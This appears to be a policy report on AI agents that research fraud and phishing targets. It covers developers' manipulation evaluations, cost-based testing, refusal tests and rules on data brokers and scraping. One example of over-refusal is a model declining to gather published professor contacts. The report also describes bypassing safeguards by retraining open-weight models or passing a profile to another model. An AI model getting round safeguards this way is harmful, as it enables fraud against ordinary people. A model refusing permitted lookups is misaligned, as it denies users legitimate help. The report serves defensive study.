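The industry is also spreading. The Associated Press reports that at least 25 new compounds have appeared in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025. A United Nations report covered by Fortune found that police pressure had pushed Asian crime groups to expand worldwide, with scam centres now operating as far away as Africa and Latin America. A sheep farmer may be receiving more messages simply because there are more scammers, some of them in new regions.

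Cryptocurrency has made it easier for scammers to collect money from victims, and American banks are rarely liable when customers authorise a payment to a scammer. Both let scammers keep more of the proceeds, which can raise profits as much as cheaper research on victims does.

Better defences could hide an effect of AI on scams. If automated research made each attempt more dangerous while defences blocked more attempts, total losses might barely change. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. In four days of May 2026, an American task force working with technology companies disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts linked to scam networks.

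### The predictions against the evidence

If cheaper research has left ordinary people less protected, more of them should be receiving messages based on facts about their lives. There is good evidence that fraudsters contact ordinary people, but little that they research them first. The evidence fits this prediction better outside fraud, where governments have used AI to help compile dossiers on private citizens. Employees with useful access to company systems are an intermediate case, because attackers research them for financial gain but aren't after the employees' own money.

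The theory also predicts that attacks on rich and powerful people will hold steady or increase. The reports from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fit this prediction. They describe many cases of attackers using AI to research officials, executives' firms and activists, and none of an attacker giving up such targets for easier ones. But the companies don't publish counts that would show a trend, and investigators may look harder for state espionage than for petty fraud.

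Smaller losses per victim would be a clearer sign that the value threshold was falling. In the Indonesian dating scam, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah in one letter. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it was about $1,200. The scammers' messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, and OpenAI thinks they probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. If they took in $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, for example, the average loss would be $300. These amounts show that scammers can profit from victims who lose modest sums, but there are no earlier figures from the same kind of scam to compare them with.

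The evidence goes against the prediction that criminals will replace generic messages with tailored ones. Many of the scams OpenAI has exposed still send their messages widely, and the more selective ones mostly target groups. Tailoring may not earn back its cost, as some of the less favourable estimates from Braunschweig suggested. Criminals may also have found that they already learn enough from ads and conversations, or they may just be slow to adopt a new method. Tailoring may still spread if criminals are only slow to adopt it, but they have no reason to start if they gain nothing from it.

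Scammers should open with more believable stories once software takes over the conversation. The dating-app studio hired real people for video calls to make itself believable. But the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 still promised guaranteed returns and "risk-free" investments, which would put off many sensible people. Herley's theory is consistent with both cases. The studio had automated most of its conversations, so it had less reason to discourage sceptical customers than scams that still rely on human workers. Two cases are too few to confirm that explanation.

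No published case of financial fraud gives both how many people an operation profiled and how many it contacted, so nobody can yet compare the two to tell whether cheap research is leading criminals to target a wider or narrower range of people. Koorimannil's records include only people he had targeted.

Banks and police could collect better evidence by asking each victim how the scammer first made contact and whether the first message contained correct personal details. Victims could answer these questions without knowing whether the scammer had used AI. If banks and police asked the same questions every year and recorded each victim's age, income and loss, they could see whether researched attacks were shifting towards poorer people.

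## Evaluating AI agents for profiling and manipulation

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and some of these tests cover manipulation. Most of the manipulation tests measure whether a model can change the mind of someone already talking to it. They reveal little about whether an agent could find and research that person, then do the same to a million others for a few cents each.

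### What developers and public bodies test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if, when interacting with people in high-stakes situations, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, DeepMind would have to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

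Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold. DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques. The rest read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous model did. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

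Akbulut and colleagues extended the method to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and to decisions about money and health. The finance task most resembles fraud, because participants could stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they chose after talking to the model. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two. A developer that tested only one subject in one country could therefore misjudge a model badly.

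In the conversations about public policy, the researchers also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It used at least one in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet it changed people's minds about equally often in both cases, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. Counting manipulative language is therefore a poor substitute for measuring results. It would probably work even worse for phishing, since a polite email from an invented colleague may contain none of the eight techniques.

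DeepMind's tests measure only persuasion. The participants come from a recruitment platform, so the model doesn't have to find them, research them or get a first reply. Akbulut and colleagues did not assess the use of models to produce deceptive material for other campaigns, and they left highly personalised techniques to future work. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says that DeepMind will next study how agents' abilities contribute to manipulation.

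OpenAI tracked persuasion in the beta version of its safety framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these categories with biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion.

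Since that change, OpenAI has tracked a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Cheap reconnaissance could well count as new, because the test is whether anyone could have done the same thing at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. It would probably not count as severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Federal Trade Commission estimated all American fraud losses in 2024 at close to $200 billion, so AI would have to roughly double fraud in the United States to reach the lower end of that range. Losses that build up one victim at a time are also not immediate, and banks and police can respond to them.

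A framework for catastrophic risks can reasonably leave out fraud, but then another test has to cover it. OpenAI's framework includes parts of the problem under other headings. Its cybersecurity category covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, and a research category on long-range autonomy mentions social engineering as a possible step in a longer attack.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The rewrite came after OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models and one of the company's models neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had not restored persuasion as a tracked category by November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new model, covered the same three categories as before.

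In 2024, Anthropic ran an early persuasion experiment in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument written by a person or a model. The models did no research on the readers. Anthropic's reports on banned accounts do cover reconnaissance, describing cases in which its models compiled files on real people. But these reports record misuse after a model's release, so they can't measure beforehand what a new model could do.

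The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion. Participants supplied their own personal information, so the study did not test reconnaissance.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its description of that risk includes personalised targeting, so it comes closer to addressing reconnaissance than DeepMind's threshold does, but developers can largely choose their own tests. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. For example, the Act bans only techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which is hard to establish before a model's release.

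An older test, Meta's CyberSecEval 3 from 2024, looked more like fraud because it had language models attempt spear phishing against victims that another language model simulated. It too measured persuasion rather than reconnaissance, because the simulated victims had no web pages for an agent to find.

### What a comparison with experts misses

Asking whether a model can match or beat a skilled human at a task, as evaluators often do, can give the wrong answer for fraud against ordinary people. In the invented example below, an attacker has $1,000 to spend, and an attempt succeeds only if the target loses money.

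| Attacker | Success rate | Cost per target | People reached | Victims | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 8% | $40 | 25 | 2 | $500 |
| Careful agent | 10% | $5 | 200 | 20 | $50 |
| Cheap agent | 1% | $0.04 | 25,000 | 250 | $4 |

A test that compares each agent's success rate with the expert's would flag the careful agent and pass the cheap one, which succeeds an eighth as often as the expert. But the cheap agent costs a thousandth as much per target as the expert, so it defrauds 125 times as many people for the same money.

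The comparison with experts is still useful for valuable targets, because an attacker who could afford to target everyone would earn more by using the careful agent on anyone worth more than about $55. An evaluation therefore needs to report both success rate and cost, since a high success rate is the greater threat to executives and a low cost is the greater threat to people with little to steal.

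An evaluation also needs a generic message for comparison. Suppose the cheap agent costs 4 cents per person and succeeds 1% of the time, which works out to $4 per victim, while an ordinary phishing email costs a tenth of a cent and succeeds 0.9% of the time. The agent then costs an extra 3.9 cents per person and raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, so each additional victim costs $39. Without that comparison, an evaluator would attribute to the agent's research victims whom a generic email would also have fooled.

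DeepMind already considers cost when it assesses cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is AI making the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. For each difficult stage, evaluators would record how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how well it repeats the task on many targets.

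For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind asked experts to estimate what each stage of major past attacks had cost and how much of the work AI could foreseeably automate. It also tested reconnaissance, as one of four key skills, using security puzzles on computer systems. The puzzles involve no human recipients, and each counts as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. A fraudster may get only one chance with each person and would not know which of 200 profiles was right. The past attacks were also among the most damaging of the last 15 years, so they are weak evidence about thousands of small thefts. DeepMind could address much of this by applying the same kind of cost analysis to its experiments on manipulation.

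### What to measure instead

The most useful single figure would be the added cost of the agent's research per additional person who takes a harmful step because of it. That cost should include failed searches, profiles of the wrong person and any human checking. Evaluators can't take people's money, but they can measure more than clicks by recording who tries to log in on a harmless test page, without storing the password.

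Such a test needs many participants, because small differences matter when an attack costs cents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 4% to 5%, an evaluator needs about 6,700 people in each group. Fewer than 600 per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between tailored and generic emails in Braunschweig.

Profiling tests should also use randomly chosen people, because a convenient sample can exaggerate the danger many times over, as the tests on anonymised interviews suggest. An evaluator could draw names from a survey panel, ask for consent, and have each person mark the facts in their profile as true or false. The results should separate people about whom the agent found nothing from those it confused with somebody else, because an attacker can skip the first group but would waste messages on the second.

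Averages can also hide which people are most exposed. A developer that tested only the people with long profiles in Braunschweig might have concluded that research hardly helped. Evaluators should therefore report success separately for people with different amounts of public information. They should measure that amount independently of the agent, since a long profile may just contain somebody else's details.

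A further test would measure whether an agent can identify who is likely to be deceived. Many employers already send their staff simulated phishing emails. With the staff's consent, an agent could profile and rank them before such an exercise, and the evaluator could then compare the ranking with the results.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 employees fall for the email. If only 20 of them are among the 1,000 employees the agent ranks highest, the ranking is no better than chance. If 100 are, employees who fall for the email are 5.4 times as likely to be in the top 1,000 as those who do not. Herley's analysis of target selection depends on this ratio. Evaluators should publish the score without the signs that produced it, because listing them would help criminals.

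### Refusing to do the research

A developer could also try to stop an attack at its first stage by training models to refuse to compile profiles for fraud. Heiding and colleagues report that the models they used in 2024 never refused to do reconnaissance. They think this is probably because safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent with tools. The models may also have had little reason to refuse, since a fraudster and a recruiter can ask for the same public facts.

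Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that commercial models from about the same time typically blocked explicit requests for phishing emails. Such a refusal comes after the agent has compiled the profile, so the attacker can still give the profile to another model or use it to write the message by hand.

Evidence on newer models is mostly indirect. In Wen and Li's 2026 tests, which included models from OpenAI and Google, the best set-ups correctly named the person behind an anonymised interview almost half the time, so those models can't have been refusing most requests. Telling agents to respect privacy greatly reduced the number of people they identified. This suggests that developers could make models more cautious, but an attacker who writes the agent's instructions would leave out the one about privacy.

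Companies differ in how often their models refuse openly harmful requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested 40 coding agents. None refused to copy a website under the study's conditions, although many failed to produce a working one. Neither study measured how often the models would refuse to research a person.

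A test of whether agents refuse harmful research requests should pair similar requests. One might ask the agent to check a job candidate's published work, and the other might ask for the same person's worries, debts and closest friends. The evaluator would count how many harmful requests the agent carries out and how many legitimate ones it refuses. The test should also record what the agent has found by the time it stops, since Wen and Li's privacy-minded agents often withheld names they had already found.

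### Objections to such tests

Testing these abilities on real people means investigating and sometimes deceiving them. Heiding and colleagues, for example, told their volunteers only afterwards that the emails were phishing. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements that participants chose between. An ethics committee chaired by outside academics supervised the work, and participants had to pass a quiz on the deception before leaving. The researchers argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, so an experiment with low stakes can still reveal a serious risk, an argument that applies especially well to fraud against ordinary people.

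A volunteer can't consent on behalf of the relatives and colleagues who appear in their profile. Evaluators can limit this intrusion by letting each volunteer check their own profile, then deleting it and keeping only the score. Deception also complicates consent, so evaluators can test profiling and deception on separate groups, so that most participants never receive a deceptive message.

The other problem is that people who have just agreed to take part may behave differently. A compulsory trial like the one in Braunschweig avoids this but gives people no choice. Asking people months in advance to accept occasional unannounced tests would be a reasonable compromise, though the volunteers might still be unusually trusting or interested in security.

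Simulated victims avoid these ethical problems, but it is doubtful whether they behave like real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with a chatbot, the model they were testing used manipulative techniques more often, probably because the chatbot behaved differently from people. The buyers in the simulated marketplace scam were also much more willing to pay than real people would be. Simulations are adequate for measuring what an agent costs to run, whether it can complete every step and when it refuses, but measuring how many people it would deceive requires human participants.

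Another objection is that most people who look someone up have a good reason. Journalists check sources, tenants check landlords, and people who get unexpected job offers have reason to check that the sender is real. A model that refused all such requests would take away a defence against fraud. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to collect professors' contact details, which universities publish so that people can use them. Counting wrongful refusals would show developers when their models refuse too often.

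A developer may be able to infer a user's purpose from a pattern of requests even when no single request makes it clear. For example, few honest users need to know the personal worries of 10,000 strangers. The safeguards Google DeepMind lists for dangerous abilities include monitoring, account moderation and identity checks, all of which work across many requests. Evaluators should therefore test whether a developer notices mass profiling, as well as whether its model refuses a single search.

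None of these safeguards constrains a criminal who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The user can retrain it not to refuse, and the developer can't see how people use it. In *Cheap Date?*, open-weight models completed simulated scams that safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked.

Google DeepMind considers the risk added by releasing a model likely to be low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. This makes sense for a single release, but every developer can make the same argument, and then none has a reason to add safeguards first. DeepMind acknowledges that some protections will help society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

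Cost-based tests would still be worth running on open-weight models. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the results are most useful before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model. If the model is already public, banks and email providers could use the results to learn what a criminal can do for four cents and which customers need the most protection.

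## Rules on the personal data that platforms expose

An agent needs information about its targets, even if it runs on an open-weight model that no company controls. Much of that information comes from websites, search companies and data sellers, which regulators can find and fine far more easily than they can find a fraudster. Rules on personal data could protect ordinary people by making usable profiles of them harder or more expensive to get, although honest people rely on the same information.

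### Where profile data comes from

In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues took email addresses from staff directories and department websites, guessed more by combining common names, and checked the guesses with a search engine. They then used a Google search service to find pages about each person. They left out sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, which might have yielded richer profiles, because collecting from them costs more and carries a greater risk of detection. The obstacles on social networks therefore deterred researchers who were imitating a criminal, but the researchers still found enough on the open web to get more clicks.

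Criminals can also use data stolen in breaches or bought from data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

| Source | Rules that apply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employer pages | Privacy law in most countries, including for data that anyone can see | Many employers have good reason to publish names and roles |
| Search engines | General privacy law | Regulators' joint statements on scraping leave out search indexing |
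| Social networks | Regulators expect platforms to guard public profiles, and platforms enforce their user agreements | Slow collection looks like ordinary browsing |
| Data brokers | Laws in four US states, including a single deletion request in California | The US consumer bureau withdrew its proposed federal rule |
| Breaches | Criminal law and duties to report a breach | Criminals who hold a copy ignore deletion requests |

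### Limits on scraping

Scraping is the automated extraction of data from web pages. Privacy authorities issued joint statements on it in August 2023 and October 2024. The second, *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024), came from 16 authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Spain but none from the United States. They say that platforms must protect public profiles from unlawful scraping, that small companies share this duty, and that a mass scraping incident can count as a data breach that the company has to report.

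Social media companies told the authorities that they limit how many profiles an account can visit in an hour or a day, watch for new accounts that start looking people up quickly, and block suspicious traffic. The authorities acknowledge that no measure stops all unlawful scraping, because careful, low-volume collection can look like a real user's activity. Limits on visits work better against mass collection than against individual lookups, so they should protect less prominent people more than prominent ones. An attacker can get one executive's profile in a single visit, but at a limit of 100 profiles a day, collecting 100,000 would take 1,000 accounts a day or one account nearly three years.

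LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, has also gone to court. Its case against hiQ Labs, an analytics company, lasted from 2017 to 2022 and ended in a settlement. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* explains that hiQ had successfully argued that scraping public pages was not "unauthorized access" under the main American anti-hacking law, but that the court had also ruled that hiQ breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and creating fake accounts. American platforms therefore seem to have a stronger case when they sue for breach of contract than when they call the scraping of public pages hacking.

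In January 2025 LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, which sold data from LinkedIn profiles, and Proxycurl closed that July. Social Media Today reported that a permanent injunction requires the company to delete the data it obtained without authorisation and to send the injunction to its customers. Proxycurl's operators explain in Nubela's *Proxycurl Shuts Down* (2025) that they could not have recovered their legal fees even if they had won, and that LinkedIn had a nearly unlimited budget. The closure shows that a rich platform can force a seller of profile data to close, but the courts never decided a contested case.

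LinkedIn sued another supplier, ProAPIs, in October 2025. The complaint alleges that ProAPIs ran an "industrial-scale fake account mill" and copied information that only logged-in members can see, according to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data*. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026) reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in principle by February 2026, on undisclosed terms.

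The complaint also shows that LinkedIn's defences are far from making profiles expensive to collect. In a passage quoted by Frank on Fraud (2025), LinkedIn says it generally restricts fake accounts within a few hours, but that some scrape hundreds of profiles first. If a fake account costs $1 to set up and collects 300 profiles before LinkedIn blocks it, each profile costs a third of a cent. To raise that to 50 cents, LinkedIn would have to block the account after two profiles, which would also lock out many real members.

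Attackers who buy the data face a similar calculation. LinkedIn alleges that ProAPIs charged thousands of dollars a month, according to CDP Institute's *LinkedIn Sues Alleged Data Scrapers*. At $3,000 a month, 1,000 profiles would cost $3 each, but 100,000 would cost three cents each, so a flat fee mainly hinders small operations. The fee may fall, since Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn’s War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps Up as AI Gets Smarter* reports that scraping on this scale would have required a team of engineers five years earlier.

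### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data that anyone can see online. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out how the law applies to AI developers in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The EDPB took comments on the July 2026 draft until 30 October.

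Under the draft, posting something on a public page does not count as consent to its collection, and neither does a website's failure to tell automated visitors to stay away. A company that scrapes without consent will usually have to show that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's interests and rights do not take precedence. It may also have to inform the people whose data it collects. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it can see, and has to tell each of them.

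A fraudster's research fails the legitimate interest test at the first step, because the interest must be lawful. But someone already committing fraud has little reason to worry about also violating privacy law. European law matters more for the companies that hold or supply the data, and the draft leaves out much of what they do. It covers scraping to train AI models but excludes brokers that scrape data only to offer it to others.

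The GDPR still applies when an agent looks up a person for a user rather than collecting training data, but the draft gives the agent's provider no specific instructions for such searches. The EDPB does warn that people may censor themselves if a model connected to web search can identify those who meant to write anonymously.

### Selling lists of likely victims

Fraudsters have bought lists of susceptible people from a major data broker. Epsilon Data Management held a database covering 100 million American households and used people's past transactions to predict who would respond to a mailing. According to the Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, two Epsilon employees knowingly sold such lists for ten years to fraudsters, whose letters promised large prizes or offered supposedly personal astrological readings. AARP, an American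 organisation for older people, reported that the company sold fraudsters data on more than 30 million consumers, some of it from charities and other legitimate clients.

One fraudster bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people. The average loss was about $109, so the scheme took modest amounts from many people rather than attacking wealthy victims one at a time. More than 12,000 of them lost money to it over 20 times. Each posted letter presumably cost far more than the three cents of an automated email. The lists made the letters affordable by selecting people likely to pay, since what people have bought by mail is good evidence of how they will respond to another mailing.

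A court sentenced the two Epsilon employees to ten and four years in prison in September 2024. Epsilon itself paid $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, under a 2021 agreement described in the Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million*. Prosecutors used fraud law rather than privacy law and had to prove that the employees knew what their clients were doing, so a broker that asks its customers no questions would be harder to convict.

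Similar lists have remained on sale. The Record's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients* reports that Datamasters, a Texas broker, sold contact details for millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions, for use in advertising. California's privacy regulator fined the company $45,000 and ordered it to stop selling Californians' data. In Infosecurity Magazine's *California Shuts Down Health Data Resales By Unregistered Brokers*, the regulator's head of enforcement warns that "in the wrong hands" such lists could be used for more than advertising. The regulator did not accuse Datamasters of supplying fraudsters.

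Other brokers sell what an attacker would need to impersonate a colleague. According to CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026), SalesIntel offers more than 200 million professional contacts, with each person's verified email address, job title, seniority and place in the organisation. It also tracks job changes, so a buyer would be less likely to write to someone about a job they had left. SalesIntel sells to marketers, and nothing in the order suggests that criminals bought from it. The company paid $36,400 for failing to register as a broker, and it is still allowed to sell the data.

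### California's single deletion request

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, requires data brokers to register with the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) and to honour deletion requests sent through one website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Californians have been able to submit requests since January 2026, and brokers had to start processing them on 1 August. According to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*, four states had data broker laws at the start of 2026, but only California let residents reach all registered brokers with a single request.

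A person enters details such as a name, email address and phone number, which DROP converts into scrambled codes. Brokers convert their own records in the same way and look for matches. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that they must delete what they find within 45 days. A broker that has only an old email address for someone may find no match, so entering more details improves the chance of deletion.

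By early October more than 550,000 people had signed up, and over 650 brokers were registered. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that 99% of these people had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. These figures are encouraging for a system that had been processing requests for only two months, but they rely on brokers' own reports and don't show how many records remain. A fraudster needs only one broker that still has the person's details. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test independently whether brokers comply.

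Brokers may keep information that a person gave them directly or that comes from public records. The larger limitation is that people have to request deletion. About 1.4% of California's 39 million residents had done so by October, and people on a list of Alzheimer's patients are probably among the least likely to make a request. A ban on selling such lists would protect them without requiring them to do anything.

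Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* reports that data brokers can be fined $200 per day for each consumer whose deletion request they ignore, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. The fine for failing to register is only $200 per day in total, which gives a dishonest broker a reason to stay off the register. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) reports 17 enforcement actions against data brokers.

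Data brokers must undergo audits from 2028. In November 2026, CalPrivacy proposed that they hire outside auditors (Appel, 2026, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*).

The federal government has moved the other way. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed applying more of the Fair Credit Reporting Act to data brokers. That law limits when a company may supply a report on a consumer and who may obtain one. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025) explains that the proposal no longer matched the bureau's reading of the law or its policy aims, and that commenters had questioned its authority to issue much of it. Consumer Reports' *CFPB withdraws proposed rule* argues that the withdrawal leaves people vulnerable to scams and identity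 theft.

### Friction as a price

A rule can protect people if it makes a profile cost more than it adds to the attacker's income, even if profiles can still be obtained. At the published click rates in Braunschweig, personalisation was worth about 20 cents per recipient at the middle conversion rate, and each email cost three cents. The table shows what the attacker would have left, in cents per recipient, if a rule raised that cost.

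| Cost of a personalised email | q = 0.6% | q = 2.35% | q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 2 | 17 | 63 |
| 10 cents | −5 | 10 | 56 |
| 20 cents | −15 | −0.5 | 46 |
| 50 cents | −45 | −30 | 16 |

If personalisation costs 50 cents, it loses money at the middle conversion rate but is still profitable at the high rate, where the extra clicks are worth about 65 cents. In the fairer comparison, which uses only employees with public information, those clicks are worth just under 50 cents, so personalisation loses money even at the high rate. The true conversion rate of phishing is unknown, so nobody can say exactly how much friction would make personalisation unprofitable.

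Friction also changes who is worth researching. At the middle conversion rate, if researching a person costs three cents, personalisation pays when a successful attacker could take more than about $21 from them. If it costs 50 cents, the threshold rises to about $349, and the share of the invented population used earlier that is above it falls from 41% to 1.4%. Friction would thus restore much of the protection that ordinary people had when research took human time, but an executive from whom an attacker could take $100,000 would remain an excellent target.

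Making research on targets more expensive works only if the attacker has to pay for every profile. Criminals who share or resell profiles can split the cost, so a 50-cent profile used by ten of them costs each five cents. More expensive research also does nothing to stop generic phishing, or scams in which the scammer starts with a random phone number and learns about the target in conversation.

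### Whether hiding data helps

WeLiveSecurity's *AI-powered OSINT*, from the security company ESET, lists a workplace, a child's school and a recent holiday among the details that make a phishing email convincing. People who follow the common advice to post less can stop sharing their holidays, but it is harder for them to stop an employer from naming its staff.

Removing some of the exposed information may help very little. In the Braunschweig trial, a thin profile was enough for personalisation to work, and the people with the longest profiles clicked least. Someone who deletes half of a long public record might leave the kind of short, clear set of facts that the software used best. The trial did not test this, because it compared different people and did not ask anyone to delete anything.

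Removing all personal details would help more, because the software could not write a personalised email to employees it found nothing about. But Czybik and colleagues consider this infeasible for universities and public bodies, which have to be open about who works for them. They recommend cutting unnecessary personal details, especially those a program can easily link to an email address. For example, a staff page could keep a person's role and drop the list of current projects and collaborators. Removing only the address would achieve less, because many organisations build addresses predictably from names.

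They put more trust in technical controls, which limit the damage after someone clicks. An employer can require a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough, and can give each employee access only to the systems they need. These controls work whether or not the attacker used a detailed profile, but they do much less for a private person who willingly sends money to a stranger. The nearest equivalent for that person is a bank that delays or questions the payment.

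### What restrictions cost

Some of the data that helps fraudsters also helps catch them. American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* points out that many companies verify identities with the names, addresses and Social Security numbers at the top of credit reports. If brokers could no longer sell this information, a bank might find it harder to tell a customer from an impostor. A rule could allow sales for identity checks and forbid them for marketing, but regulators would have to verify what buyers do with the data.

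Journalists use public records and staff pages to find out who someone is and who they work for. California's exemption for public records keeps this possible, but it also leaves the records available to fraudsters.

Researchers need large amounts of data, so their collection can look like scraping. Several of the profiling tests described earlier used public posts from Reddit, Instagram or Hacker News. If platforms blocked all such collection, outsiders could no longer measure what agents can learn, while criminals would keep trying to collect the data. European law already requires platforms to give researchers large-scale access in some circumstances. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its co-signatories favour providing this access through a controlled channel with credentials and activity logs, but note that not every country's privacy law makes an exception for research.

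A platform that limits scraping also limits its competitors. In July 2025 LinkedIn settled a case alleging that its data-access contracts helped it dominate professional networking. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Settles Professional Social Networking Monopoly Claims* (2025) reports that LinkedIn would stop enforcing certain "noncompetition" terms under the proposed deal. LinkedIn has a duty to protect its members, but it also has a commercial interest in deciding who else can use their profiles. Regulators should therefore check whether each restriction reduces mass profiling before accepting it as a privacy measure.

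Charging a small fee per profile would do less harm than a ban. If the fee were 50 cents, a reporter who checks 20 people would pay $10, while a fraudster who profiles 100,000 would pay $50,000. A researcher studying 100,000 accounts would also pay $50,000, which is a good reason to give approved researchers separate access.

### Search tools run by AI providers

AI companies whose agents search the web could also make reconnaissance harder. They could limit how many named people one account can research in a day and have their agents respect websites that refuse automated visits. Regulators could start from the joint statement on scraping, which requires companies to follow privacy law when they use scraped personal data to operate AI systems as well as to develop them. California's data broker register could also help, because brokers must disclose whether they have shared data with developers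 of generative AI, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

Limits on AI companies alone would not have affected the attack simulated in Braunschweig, because the researchers ran their models on their own computers. They still depended on Google to find the pages, at about half a cent per person. Google would have had to charge about 95 times as much to raise the total cost of an email to 50 cents, and that price would ruin many honest businesses that use the same service.

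A narrower limit on bulk searches for individual email addresses might be practical. Few honest customers need to run thousands of these searches, so a search company could restrict them without raising prices for everyone else. Attackers who had to start from names instead would profile the wrong person more often.
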